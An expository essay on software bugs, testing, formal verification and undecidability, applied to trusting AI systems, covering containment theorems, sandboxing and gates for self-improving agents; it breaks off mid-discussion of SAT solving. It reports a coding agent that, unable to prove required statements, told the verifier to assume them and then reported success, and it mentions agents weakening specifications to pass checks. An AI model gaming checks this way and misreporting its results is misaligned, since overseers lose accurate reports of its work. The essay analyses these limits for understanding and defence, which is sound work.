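# Software Bugs, Verification and Trust in AI Systems

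## The argument and the terms it uses

A software bug is an error in a program that makes it behave differently than intended for some inputs or in some circumstances. Programmers find bugs mostly by testing, which means running a program on chosen or random inputs and checking the results. Where failure would have serious consequences, some engineers also use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program, or a model of it, meets a precise written requirement for every input the proof covers. Neither method completely guarantees that a program will behave as intended. For several decades, computer scientists have argued that certain systems, including artificial intelligence (AI), therefore do not deserve trust, however carefully their makers check them.

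Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. People write software with bugs in it.
2. Testing samples only part of what a program can do, so it cannot rule bugs out.
3. No general method decides whether any given program is correct, and proving programs correct one at a time costs too much.
4. AI systems are software.
5. Therefore checks cannot make AI systems trustworthy.

The claim that people write buggy software is empirical, and researchers can settle it by counting errors in real programs. The claim about testing is partly arithmetic, because if a program has more possible inputs than anyone can try, some will always go untested. How much researchers can infer about those inputs from a long run of passed tests depends on statistics and on how closely the tests resemble real use. The third premise combines a theorem with an empirical claim about how much work verification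 takes. Under the theorem, which is related to Alan Turing's result on the halting problem, correctness is undecidable, meaning that no single procedure can determine correctly and in finite time whether any given program is correct. People can still prove particular programs correct, and the work this takes can fall. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI coding agents write and verify an encryption program with about six hours of human supervision. He estimated that comparable work would take a junior developer about six weeks, but he calls this single comparison illustrative only.

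The conclusion does not follow from the premises as stated, which show at most that checks leave some doubt about some programs. To conclude that these programs are untrustworthy, one must also assume that trust requires certainty, or that the remaining doubt is too large for the task. Much of the disagreement is about this unstated assumption.

### Three things called "AI code"

The premise that AI systems are software hides an ambiguity, because people use "AI code" for three different things.

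Training and serving code is the ordinary software that trains an AI model and runs it for users. Programmers write it, it has bugs in the usual sense, and the argument applies to it as it would to a payroll system.

The weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how a neural network behaves. Nobody writes them, so evidence about human programming errors does not directly apply to them. Suppose the training code correctly adjusts the weights until the model's answers match a large set of examples. If some of the examples contain dangerous medical advice, the model may give dangerous medical advice too. Searching the training code would not find a bug, and proving the code correct would not prevent the bad advice. The premise about testing does apply strongly to weights, because a language model that reads prompts of 100 word-pieces from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10<sup>470</sup>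 possible inputs.

AI-written code means programs produced by an AI model for any purpose. In *TrustedCode*, Danial (2026) cites reports that AI generates about 30% of the Python code that programmers contribute to GitHub, the code-sharing site. Because a model writes this code instead of a person, the claim about human error needs new evidence from coding models. The premises about testing and proof still apply, because they don't depend on who wrote the program.

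Who wrote the program does matter in one respect, because a coding agent that works until a check passes may find it easier to defeat the check than to fix the program. One of the agents in Philipp's project could not prove some required statements about its code, so it inserted an instruction telling the verifier to assume them, then reported success. A human reviewer caught the inserted instruction.

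### A sorting routine and its specification

A small example is enough to define the remaining terms. A programmer writes a routine that should take a list of numbers and return the same numbers from smallest to largest. It correctly returns 1, 2, 3 for the list 3, 1, 2, but it returns 1, 3 for the list 3, 1, 3 because it drops repeated values. This is a bug, and a tester who tries only lists without repeats will never see it.

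To prove anything about the routine, the programmer first needs a specification, a statement of what the program must do that is precise enough to check the program against. Requiring only that the output be in order is too weak. For an output b₁, b₂, …, bₘ, this means that bᵢ ≤ bᵢ₊₁ for every neighbouring pair. The buggy routine meets this specification, and so does a routine that ignores its input and always returns an empty list, since an empty list has no neighbouring pairs.

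Formal verification of that useless routine would succeed. The programmer could write the proof in a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq, which is software that checks each step of proofs written by people or AI models. The kernel, the small part of the proof assistant that accepts or rejects each proof, would correctly accept this one because it contains no mistakes.

The repair is to add a second condition, that every value must occur in the output exactly as often as in the input. For plain numbers the two conditions together allow only one output for each input, so a program can no longer meet the specification by returning an empty list or dropping repeated values. The user may still have wanted the largest number first, or an answer within a millisecond. A machine can check whether a program meets its specification, because that is a mathematical question, but whether the specification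 is the right one depends on what people want, and nothing can be proved until someone has written that down. *Beyond Type-checking*, a 2026 paper on machine-generated specifications, accordingly treats writing the specification, writing the code and proving that the two agree as separate tasks.

Problems like the empty list also occur in practice. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents write all the code and proofs, and one danger it lists is that an agent might weaken a specification until it is trivial. The system guards against this by freezing each specification after human review, though its designers concede that people can freeze a wrong one. A specification can also be too weak by mistake. Philipp's agents wrote a version of SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, and swapped two fields in the formula that produces the encryption keys. Every proof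 passed because nobody had specified the order of the fields. A test revealed the error when the program exchanged messages with OpenSSH, an independent implementation, which could not read the first encrypted packet.

Engineers use the term "trusted base" for everything that must be right for a proof to hold of the running system. For the sorting routine, it includes the specification, the proof checker, any unproved code that passes the routine its list, and the assumed behaviour of the hardware. Philipp's own inventory adds the compiler, which translates the proved source code into machine instructions and could introduce an error, and leaks of secret data through the time a computation takes. His project passed 49,280 separate proof checks, but none of them covered any item in the inventory.

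### From Dijkstra to Yampolskiy

The premise about testing goes back to the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1972), he considered a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2<sup>54</sup> possible pairs, about 18 quadrillion, and testing them all at some tens of microseconds each would take more than 10,000 years. Anyone who treats the circuit as a black box can therefore test only a negligible fraction of the pairs. Dijkstra concluded that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...".

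The remark is too strong if taken literally. Hillel Wayne, in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, points out that trying every input does prove a program correct when the number of inputs is finite. Two 8-bit numbers have only 65,536 possible pairs, which a computer can test in a moment. Testing the 27-bit circuit this way would take too long. The remark holds well enough for most sizeable programs, and *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) gives a recent example from its audit of entries to a programming competition for fast matrix routines. The audited entries had all passed every check the organisers ran. The fourth-ranked entry used its own fast methods on some inputs and a standard method on others, and the fast methods failed on three inputs in the audit.

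Dijkstra still thought programs could be trusted, but he wanted programmers to stop treating them as black boxes and to build them so that a person could reason about their structure. He also saw that this would be demanding, because if a program has N parts and each is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with a probability of roughly p<sup>N</sup>. A program with a thousand parts, each 99.9% likely to be correct, has about a 37% chance of being correct.

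David Parnas used such worries to argue against a particular system. In March 1983 President Reagan had called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles obsolete, and the Pentagon convened a panel on the computing this defence would need. Parnas, who had worked on software for military aircraft, resigned from the panel in June 1985. He submitted eight essays with his resignation letter, and they appeared together as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985).

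Parnas began with the reasons why software is generally less reliable than other engineering products. Continuous functions describe most traditional machines, so a small change in input makes a small change in output, and engineers can rule out surprises by keeping the parts within their normal range. This doesn't apply to software, which moves between separate states. Computer hardware also has a vast number of states, but manufacturers build it from many copies of small circuits that they can test exhaustively. Programs have little such repetition. Parnas accepted that mathematical logic might one day serve software as calculus serves bridges, but found that a program's logical description was often harder to understand than the program itself. He then gave six features of the proposed system that would make these problems worse.

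| Feature of the missile defence | What Parnas inferred |
|---|---|
| Nobody could know the characteristics of targets and decoys before the battle | Programmers would have to build in assumptions that the enemy could falsify on the day |
| An attacker could disable any part of the network of computers, sensors and weapons | Methods for surviving partial failure work only if failures are predictable, unlikely and independent, with capacity to spare and flexible deadlines |
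| Nobody could test the system under realistic conditions | No large system had ever entered service without such tests, and bugs appear in battle even after them |
| The war would end too soon for human intervention | Software becomes reliable through repairs in the field, and there would be no time for any |
| The computations had absolute deadlines and an unforeseeable load | Engineers could not work out a worst-case schedule in advance |
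| Many sensors and weapons, each with large and changing software of its own, had to work together | Difficulty grows with size, with the number of independently changing parts and with the connections between them |

Most of the other essays dealt with possible remedies. Parnas wrote that ordinary programmers think through a program in the order the computer will execute it, lose track as branches and simultaneous processes multiply, and then repair the result by trial and error. He had been trying out better methods on a Navy program since 1977. These reduced errors but did not eliminate them, and they depended on experience with similar systems, of which there were none. AI researchers of the time copied rules of thumb from human experts and added a new rule whenever a case went wrong, which made their programs hard to predict. Automatic programming, which generates code from a specification,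 would need a specification that nobody knew how to write, and people make mistakes in specifications as they do in programs.

Proof fared no better. The proved programs Parnas had seen were well under 500 lines long and did neat mathematical tasks. The available techniques coped badly with processes that share memory, and there were none for programs that must survive unknown hardware failures. Long proofs that only their author reads are unreliable in any case. And without a trustworthy specification, he did not know what a proof would mean if he had one. (The eighth essay criticised the way the Pentagon funded research.)

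The figure of 500 lines is out of date. Philipp's collection contains 77,700 lines, though the proofs for its communication protocols rule out only crashes and similar run-time errors. The point about specifications has held up much better. Parnas's case is also narrower than the argument that opened this section. He thought everyday military software was probably incorrect, but that people could still use it because they test it in real conditions and fix it. Neither was possible for missile defence. By the same reasoning, an AI service that its developer can watch and correct every day is in a better position than an AI system that must act correctly in a single emergency nobody can rehearse.

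Other computer scientists immediately joined the dispute. Herbert Lin's *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense* (1985), in Scientific American, warned that reliable software for such a defence might be impossible. A draft *Statement on SDI* (1985), in the files of John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, replies to colleagues who made that claim.

M. G. Rodd applied the argument to AI in "Safe AI, is this possible?", the first keynote at a workshop in Hong Kong in December 1994 and a journal article the next year. The workshop papers, which Ng and Hung (1995) edited as *Safety, Reliability and Applications of Emerging Intelligent Control Technologies*, covered industrial controllers that used neural networks, fuzzy logic and similar techniques. Rodd started from the engineer's maxim that anything that can fail will fail. He argued that because nobody can fully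 test even a simple piece of code, "only very vague estimates of any program's reliability seem ever to be possible" (quoted in Yampolskiy, 2020, *On Controllability of AI*).

The maxim applies to bridges and valves as well as programs, so it cannot by itself show that software deserves less trust. Rodd's argument therefore depends on the claim about vague estimates, and that claim was too sweeping. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) notes that engineers produced numerical estimates for the protection software of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1990s. It adds that much embedded software is small enough for millions of tests, and that some useful algorithms are small enough to test completely. Ruess and Burton (2022), who reused Rodd's question in the title of *Safe AI*, aimed to reduce uncertainty to a tolerable level.

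The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes the most general version of the argument in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016), starting from mathematics. He argues that anyone or anything that checks a proof may make mistakes and so needs another checker, and this regress never ends in certainty. Checking a program is a special case of checking a proof, so the same limit applies to software, which is full of bugs anyway. AI is "one particular type of software", and is harder to verify because it learns new behaviour and acts in situations its designers did not foresee. He concludes that AI is "unverifiable and so potentially unsafe".

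"Unverifiable" here means that no check yields complete certainty. Every theorem in mathematics is also unverifiable in this sense, as Yampolskiy accepts, so the word does not distinguish a well-checked system from a carelessly checked one. He also grants that probabilistic checking can provide as much assurance as people are willing to commit resources to. He considers imperfect assurance dangerous because, as he states in the 2020 paper, partial safety does not count as safety when the survival of humanity is in question. Someone who rejects that standard can accept all his other premises and still trust some AI systems for some purposes.

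The 2020 paper also addresses an objection from AI safety researchers that designers never have to verify an arbitrary program, because they can choose to build one whose safety they can check. Yampolskiy replies that a leading machine-learning conference draws some 10,000 people, while its safety workshop draws about 100. Even if safety researchers were ten times as productive as their colleagues, he estimates, they would have about a 9% chance of building the first human-level AI, leaving a 91% chance that it would be an "arbitrary" one. He thereby treats a system built by people outside the safety field as a random draw from all possible programs. It isn't one, because its builders also choose its design, training data and tests. His reply is stronger when applied to a model's weights, since training selects them and no designer can tell from them what the model will do.

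*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) states the argument mathematically. A system is "safe" if it never makes a false claim, "trusted" if people assume it is safe, and an artificial general intelligence if it always matches or exceeds human ability. Under these definitions, no system can be all three, because any safe and trusted system will be unable to solve some problems that a human can easily and provably solve. The authors add that real deployments may rely on other, more practical meanings of safety and trust.

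## Theorems on what no program checker can decide

The claim that no general method can decide whether a program is correct goes back to Alan Turing's 1936 work on what machines can compute. Its best-known form is the halting problem, which is to determine from a program's text and an input whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Programmers often solve it for particular programs, but it is undecidable in general.

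The proof takes three steps:

1. Suppose someone has written a program H that always gives the right answer.
2. Use H to write another program, D. It takes the text of any program P and runs H to find out whether P would stop if it received its own text as input. If H answers "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H answers "runs forever", D stops.
3. Now run D on its own text. If H answers that D stops, D loops forever. If H answers that D runs forever, D stops. H is wrong either way, so no such program exists.

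The proof does not depend on how H works, so a faster computer or a better algorithm cannot help. An AI model cannot help either, because it is also a program.

Anyone can confirm that a program stops by running it until it does, but no method can confirm, for every program that runs forever, that it never stops. If such a method existed, someone could run it alongside the program, and one of the two would eventually show whether the program stops, which no method can do for every program.

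### From stopping to safety

People who check programs usually want to know whether a program will do something forbidden, and the halting problem makes that undecidable too. For any computation C, we can write a program that runs C in isolation and then performs the forbidden action. This program is safe exactly when C never ends. A procedure that decides whether any given program is safe would therefore solve the halting problem.

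The same construction proves a much broader result, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice's theorem states that a property of programs is undecidable if it depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others lack it. The proof starts with a program that runs forever without producing anything. If this program lacks the property, we choose a program Q that has it and write a new program that silently runs C and then behaves like Q. The new program has the property exactly when C ends. (If the program that runs forever has the property, we choose a Q that lacks it.) When Q is a correct sorting routine, the new program sorts lists correctly exactly when C ends, so no procedure can decide for every program whether it sorts correctly. The theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it is under 500 lines long.

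*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a short, readable program whose safety is an open mathematical question. The program checks the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number from 4 upwards is such a sum, as with 8 = 3 + 5, so the program never opens the safe if and only if the conjecture is true. In November 2026 Pérez-Acle described the conjecture as open, with no counterexample below 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>. He ran the program for a million steps, in which it checked every even number up to 2,000,004 and left the safe closed. At step 1,001, the same test caught a program built on the false claim that every square is below one million.

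A proof of the conjecture would settle the question for this program. The Riemann hypothesis, a claim about how the prime numbers are distributed, can also be stated as the claim that a certain search never succeeds. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that a human proof of it emerged in November 2026, while mathematicians were still verifying an AI proof. Once they have verified a proof, they can certify that a program that opens the safe only if this search succeeds will never open it.

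Not every open conjecture works this way. Pérez-Acle offers the Collatz conjecture as another example. According to the conjecture, repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd n by 3n + 1 eventually leads to 1 from any positive whole number. But a counterexample might be a number whose sequence grows forever, and there is no obvious way to recognise such a number in finite time. A program searching for counterexamples might therefore leave the safe closed even if the conjecture were false.

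### Which rules a checker can confirm

Pérez-Acle imagines an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that decides whether each one may run. The gatekeeper can read the code and run it for any length of time, but it must back every verdict with a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check in finite time. For a program that opens a safe, the certificate could be the number of steps it takes to do so. Pérez-Acle examines three rules.

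| Rule | Can a checker confirm every violation? | Can a checker confirm all compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety: never perform a forbidden action | Yes, by running the program until it performs the action | No, because the next step may be the forbidden one |
| Confidentiality: publish the same output whatever the secret is | No, because a run that seems to have stopped short may only be slow | No, because outputs that agree so far may differ later |
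| Response: eventually answer every request | No, because the answer to an unanswered request may still come | No, because the program may fail on some later request |

Pérez-Acle also proved a general condition for rules about visible behaviour. A checker can confirm compliance with a rule only if, for each compliant program, some finite record of its behaviour is enough to prove compliance, whatever the program does later. "Publishes a signed statement before acting" meets this condition, and he advises people to write rules in this form where they can. Many things people want from AI systems, such as never leaking a password, do not meet it.

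For any sound checker, meaning one that never certifies an unsafe program, there is a safe program that it can never certify and that is only a constant number of bits longer than the checker. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and does something unsafe if it finds one. If a certificate existed, the program would be unsafe and the checker would have certified it wrongly. So there is no certificate, the search never ends, and the program is safe.

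A time limit makes all three rules decidable. To find out whether a program opens the safe within T steps, the gatekeeper can run it for T steps in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage. No checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program. For any checker, Pérez-Acle constructs a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of the verdict. If the checker finishes early enough for the program to do this within T steps, the verdict is wrong.

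He tested how often such difficulties arise by generating 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, an eight-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones. A 64-step test missed only two unsafe programs of any length, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. For the confidentiality rule, however, the test wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs no matter how long it ran. The rejected programs published the same endless sequence at different speeds in their two runs, so the outputs never matched when the test compared them.

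The results were very different when Pérez-Acle wrote programs to defeat particular checkers. He tried eight checkers, each against its own adversary and with eight different time limits. The checker that ran the program for the full time limit was right every time, and the other seven were wrong every time. He concludes that the hard cases are adversarial, not typical. Random strings of instructions don't look much like real software, so his error rates don't apply there. The contrast between random and adversarial programs still matters for AI-written code, because coding agents sometimes try to defeat a check, as one did in Philipp's project.

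### Theorems about containing and verifying AI

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied the halting argument to a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any person. They assumed that programmers could define harm precisely and that the AI's programming language contained an operation that harms people. A program that runs an arbitrary computation and then performs this operation is harmful if and only if the computation ends, so a perfect harm detector would solve the halting problem. To apply this result to the AI itself, they also assumed that it could run any program and that its input, the state of the world, could include any program. They concluded that total containment is impossible in principle.

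The theorem is correct, but the conclusion depends on an unusual definition of containment, which requires a control system to stop the AI whenever it would do harm and let it act at all other times. The theorem shows that no algorithm can always do both. A system that blocked everything it could not show to be harmless would fail the definition, although most people would say it contained the AI. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that the practical consequence, at best, is "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in deciding whether a machine is harmful. They also use Rice's theorem to argue that nobody can decide in general whether a machine is superintelligent. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) disputes this argument, finding that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether a machine has a given trait.

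In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge answered the containment argument mainly by arguing that its theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers want to know about particular ones. They pointed out that Pythagoras's theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

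This reply is right about most programs but doesn't cover those that run any code they receive. An interpreter, a program that runs other programs, may be short and familiar, yet no checker can decide for every input whether it will do something forbidden. That is why Alfonseca and colleagues assumed that a superintelligence could run any program. CSER responded that developers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines, since the problems people want solved are not arbitrary.

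Many AI agents now write and run their own code, so developers often give up this option. Developers can still limit what that code can access. If the code runs in a sandbox with no access to the forbidden operation, its safety does not depend on whether it ever stops. Sandboxing works for harms that involve an identifiable operation, such as sending a file over the network. It helps much less with a rule like "do not harm humans", because an endless variety of ordinary operations can harm people.

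Alfonseca and colleagues considered restricting the AI to programs that people can verify, and rejected the idea. They argued that existing verification techniques handle only highly restricted classes of programs, whereas a superintelligence would use a language that can express any computation and would take the whole world as its input. But such a language can also express very simple programs, such as the CSER researchers' example of one that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. Whether a useful superintelligence could be a program that people can verify is an open engineering question, and the halting problem does not settle it.

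In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that no AI can be both fully general and certifiably safe over time. He defines a general AI as one that can carry out any computation and rewrite itself without restriction. For an AI that stays the same, he relies on Rice's theorem. To answer the objection that real hardware is finite, he cites Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, which implies that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that hold in every finite structure. It follows that no procedure can certify every true claim about safety across all possible finite machines. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that exhaustive search can decide the question for any one fixed finite system, though it may take impractically long. His case against verifying a particular AI therefore depends on self-modification, because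 the AI may become a different system after the check.

His theorem on self-modification considers update rules that turn some safe programs into unsafe ones. Under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether an update will leave the program's safety status unchanged. From this he infers that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can receive lasting certification.

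The inference fails because the theorem only rules out a method that works for all self-modifying programs. Someone may still be able to prove that a particular one will stay safe. For example, suppose a program is safe if it answers every question, and the starting program answers 0 to everything. The update rule checks the program's answer to one fixed question. If the answer is even, the update adds 2 to all the program's answers, and if it is odd, the updated program never answers anything again. This rule makes some safe programs unsafe, and it meets the theorem's other conditions. The starting program's answers change to 2, then 4, then 6, and so on forever, but a short proof by induction shows that every version answers every question.

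Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a second AI cannot solve the problem by supervising the first, because a supervisor able to check a general AI would have to be a general AI itself and would need its own supervisor. This overlooks that checking a proof is easier than finding one. An AI can find a proof that it meets a specification, and a small, fixed program can check each step.

### A limit based on complexity

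In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) derives a limit on verification from the amount of information in the cases a verifier must judge. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, while the record of a million coin tosses almost always has a complexity of about a million bits.

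Hasan's theorem shows that for any sound proof system there is some n beyond which the system can prove no statement of the form "case x complies with the policy, and its complexity is greater than n". If the system could prove such statements for arbitrarily large n, a program could search all possible proofs for one with a given n and print the x it mentions. The program would need to contain only the proof system and n, so its length would be at most c + O(log n) for some constant c. For large n this is less than n, so a program shorter than n would print a string whose complexity is greater than n, which is a contradiction.

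Hasan concludes that no verifier can certify all compliant cases whose complexity exceeds a given bound. But the proof establishes only that the verifier cannot prove that a case is complex. The verifier may still be able to prove that the case complies. For example, if a policy requires every reply to contain an even number of characters, compliant replies can be arbitrarily complex, yet a short program can certify all of them by counting characters. Some policies are undecidable, but that has to be shown for each policy separately, and complexity alone does not show it. The recommended remedy, attaching a proof of compliance to each case, also conflicts with the conclusion, because if the proof system contained no proof that a case complies, there would be nothing to attach.

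### Systems that improve themselves

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, studied AI agents that propose changes to themselves. A "gate", such as a set of tests or an automated reviewer, must accept or reject each candidate change. They proved that no automatic gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and nothing else. For any gate, they constructed a candidate that runs the gate on the candidate's own code, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. Adding randomness to the gate's decisions doesn't remove the limit. Keeping the gate's code secret may stop an attacker from finding such a candidate, but the candidate still exists. The theorem doesn't cover a gate that consults a person.

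The result assumes that candidates can run for an unlimited time and that their behaviour can depend on the gate. If there is a fixed number of candidates and each has a time limit, the gate can test them all and find an improvement if there is one, measured by performance within the limit.

That measure can be misleading even when nobody is trying to defeat the gate. Suppose a program can solve 100 tasks but exceeds the time limit on all of them, so it scores zero. Each update makes the program fast enough on one task and breaks another. The gate accepts every update because the timed score goes up by one. After 50 updates the timed score is 50, but the program can now solve only 50 of the 100 tasks even without a time limit. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss.

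*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) analyzes gates that accept or reject updates statistically, using features that safe and unsafe updates have in common. A gate that accepts a fraction δ of unsafe updates can accept at most a fraction Cδ<sup>β</sup> of safe ones, where β is less than 1 and C depends on how much the two groups overlap. To keep the total risk finite over an endless series of updates, δ must shrink towards zero. If δ shrinks like 1/n² at the n-th update, then under Scrivens's assumptions the gate accepts only a finite number of safe updates on average, and improvement eventually stops. Some slower ways of reducing δ avoid this outcome.

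The limit does not apply to a gate that accepts only updates it can prove safe, because its δ is zero. Scrivens calculates that, over a million updates with a total risk budget of 1, a statistical gate could accept about 87 safe updates, while a proof-based gate could accept about 500,000. For the second figure, Scrivens assumes that the gate can prove half of all safe updates safe, which nobody has shown for a large AI model. On GPT-2, a small language model, Scrivens's proof-based gate accepted 35.2% of safe updates, but its guarantee depended on constants that Scrivens had estimated, not proved.

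### Programs written to be checked

Designers can choose to write programs they can verify, as the safety researchers whom Yampolskiy answered had pointed out. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gives the same reply to people who cite the halting problem, and *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) bases its wider programme for AI safety on it. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) similarly finds that alignment is undecidable for an arbitrary AI model, but that developers can construct a set of models that are provably aligned.

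One simple restriction is to require every loop to have a fixed number of repetitions. Every program then ends, so the halting problem no longer arises. But if inputs can be any size, some questions about these programs remain undecidable. For example, a program could receive an even number greater than 2 and open the safe if that number is not the sum of two primes. It always finishes, but it keeps the safe closed for every input only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. The designer must therefore also limit the inputs, or write the program so that its safety can be proved.

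In proof-carrying code, a program comes with a proof that it meets its specification. Tegmark and Omohundro trace the idea to George Necula's 1998 thesis. The program's producer must find the proof, and the recipient's computer only has to check it, which it can always do in finite time. If the checker is sound, every program it accepts meets the specification. But it will reject the Goldbach program until someone proves the conjecture, even if the program is safe.

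Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a 2003 design for a self-improving system, rewrites its own code only after finding a proof that the change will raise its expected utility. Moser and colleagues show that a system following this kind of rule never accepts a change that makes things worse by the chosen measure, but must miss infinitely many real improvements.

Proof-carrying code suits AI-written programs better than it suits neural network weights. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that powerful proof-carrying programs will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models appear too messy to verify easily. They hope AI will instead extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code with a proof.

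Working systems already reject some safe programs. The verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system, admits only those it can prove safe. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper can meet all its requirements if it has a checkable list that contains every program it must admit and none it must refuse.

The number of safe programs that such a checker rejects depends on its methods. In a test on all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions in a small language, Pérez-Acle's checks determined whether the program was safe in 98.2% of cases, with no mistakes. A cruder rule, which rejects anything that contains the forbidden operation, did much worse on simple machine models, accepting 71.9% of the safe models with three states and 47.3% of those with five. For AI-written code, a false rejection may matter little, because the model can often rewrite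 the program in a form that the checker accepts.

Real computers also have finite memory, which makes questions about them decidable in principle. A machine with m bits of memory has 2<sup>m</sup> possible states. If it runs for more than 2<sup>m</sup> steps without outside input, it must return to an earlier state and then repeat itself, so watching it for that long reveals everything it will ever do. But one kilobyte of memory, or 8,192 bits, has 2<sup>8192</sup> states, about 10<sup>2466</sup>, and nobody can wait that long. Pérez-Acle's argument about time limits shows that, for some programs, an always-correct checker has no method substantially faster than watching.

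A neural network takes a fixed number of steps to process an input of fixed length, so the halting problem does not arise for a single pass through its weights. A checker could in principle decide whether any 100-token prompt leads to a forbidden output by trying every such prompt, but there are far too many to test.

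## The cost of checking software and neural networks

The number of states a program can be in multiplies with every variable the programmer adds. A 32-bit integer has about 4.3 billion possible values, and ten of them have about 2 × 10<sup>96</sup> combinations. Computer scientists call this growth state explosion. Running several processes at once adds to it, because their steps can interleave in different orders. Two processes of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and three can interleave in about 5.6 trillion.

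A checker can describe many states together instead of visiting them one at a time. The formula x < y covers about half of the pairs of values that x and y can take, and a checker can reason about it without listing any of them. A checker can also ignore detail, for example by recording only whether a number is positive, negative or zero. The check then takes much less computation, but it raises false alarms when the program's safety depends on the ignored detail.

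One widely used method checks whether a program can fail within a given number of steps by translating the question into a formula whose variables are the individual bits in the computer's memory. Any setting of the bits that makes the formula true describes a failure. If no such setting exists, the program cannot fail within that number of steps.

### Satisfiability solvers

The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is to decide whether some assignment of true and false values to a formula's variables makes the formula true. In 3-SAT, the formula is a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c", each with at most three variables, and all the clauses must be true at once. A formula with n variables has 2<sup>n</sup> possible assignments. Finding one that makes the formula true may be hard, but anyone can check a proposed assignment quickly by reading through the clauses.

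3-SAT is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, explains that a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would give one for every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. Whether such an algorithm exists is the P versus NP question, which remains open.

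Solvers nevertheless handle many formulas that come from real programs. For example, a routine that returns the absolute value of a 32-bit number might leave positive numbers and zero alone, and remove the minus sign from a negative number by flipping every bit and adding 1. This works for every negative number except the lowest, −2,147,483,648, which the routine returns unchanged because the largest positive number that fits in 32 bits is 2,147,483,647. A million random tests would have about a 0.02% chance of including that number.

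A solver can find the bug with almost no searching by working backwards from the failure, because each deduction forces the next. If the result is negative, its first bit is 1. The input must have been negative too, so its first bit was also 1, and flipping turned that bit into 0. Adding 1 can turn it back into 1 only if a carry passes through the other 31 bits, which must therefore all be 1 after flipping. Those bits were all 0 in the input, and the only such negative number is −2,147,483,648.

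When no value is forced, the solver guesses one and follows the consequences. If the guess leads to a conflict, most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL) to find the cause and add a clause that prevents the same conflict. Suppose a formula with 100 variables includes the clauses "not a or b", "not a or c" and "not b or not c". The solver has already guessed values for 50 other variables when it guesses that a is true. The first two clauses then force b and c to be true, which violates the third. The solver traces the conflict back to a and adds the clause "not a" to the formula, which rules out half of all 2<sup>100</sup> assignments. A simpler search might run into the same conflict every time it changed one of the 50 earlier guesses.

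Formulas made from programs often suit this method because most of their variables appear in only a few clauses, and guessing the values of a few variables determines many others. But no theory fully explains which formulas are easy, and a short program can produce a very hard one. For example, a program could multiply two whole numbers greater than 1 and open a safe if the product is a particular 617-digit number. To find inputs that open the safe, a solver would have to factor that number, and a common form of encryption is secure only if factoring such numbers is infeasible.

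### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is NP-complete, but that does not determine how long it takes to solve. Trying every assignment takes about 2<sup>n</sup> steps. Cook notes that the Monien–Speckenmeyer algorithm of 1985 reduced the base from 2 to the golden ratio, about 1.618. The online problem page *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)* gives about 1.307<sup>n</sup> as the best proven bound as of August 2026. For 100 variables, ignoring smaller factors, these three bounds are about 10<sup>30</sup>, 8 × 10<sup>20</sup> and 4 × 10<sup>11</sup> steps.

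All three are exponential, since each new variable multiplies the time by a fixed factor. Beame wrote in *CSE 599I Course Notes* (2024) that after more than 50 years of research, the best worst-case algorithms for NP-complete problems barely improved on brute force. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2<sup>cn</sup> steps in the worst case. A stronger version, SETH, states that for every ε > 0 there is a clause length k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in 2<sup>(1−ε)n</sup> steps, so with long enough clauses no algorithm does much better than trying every assignment.

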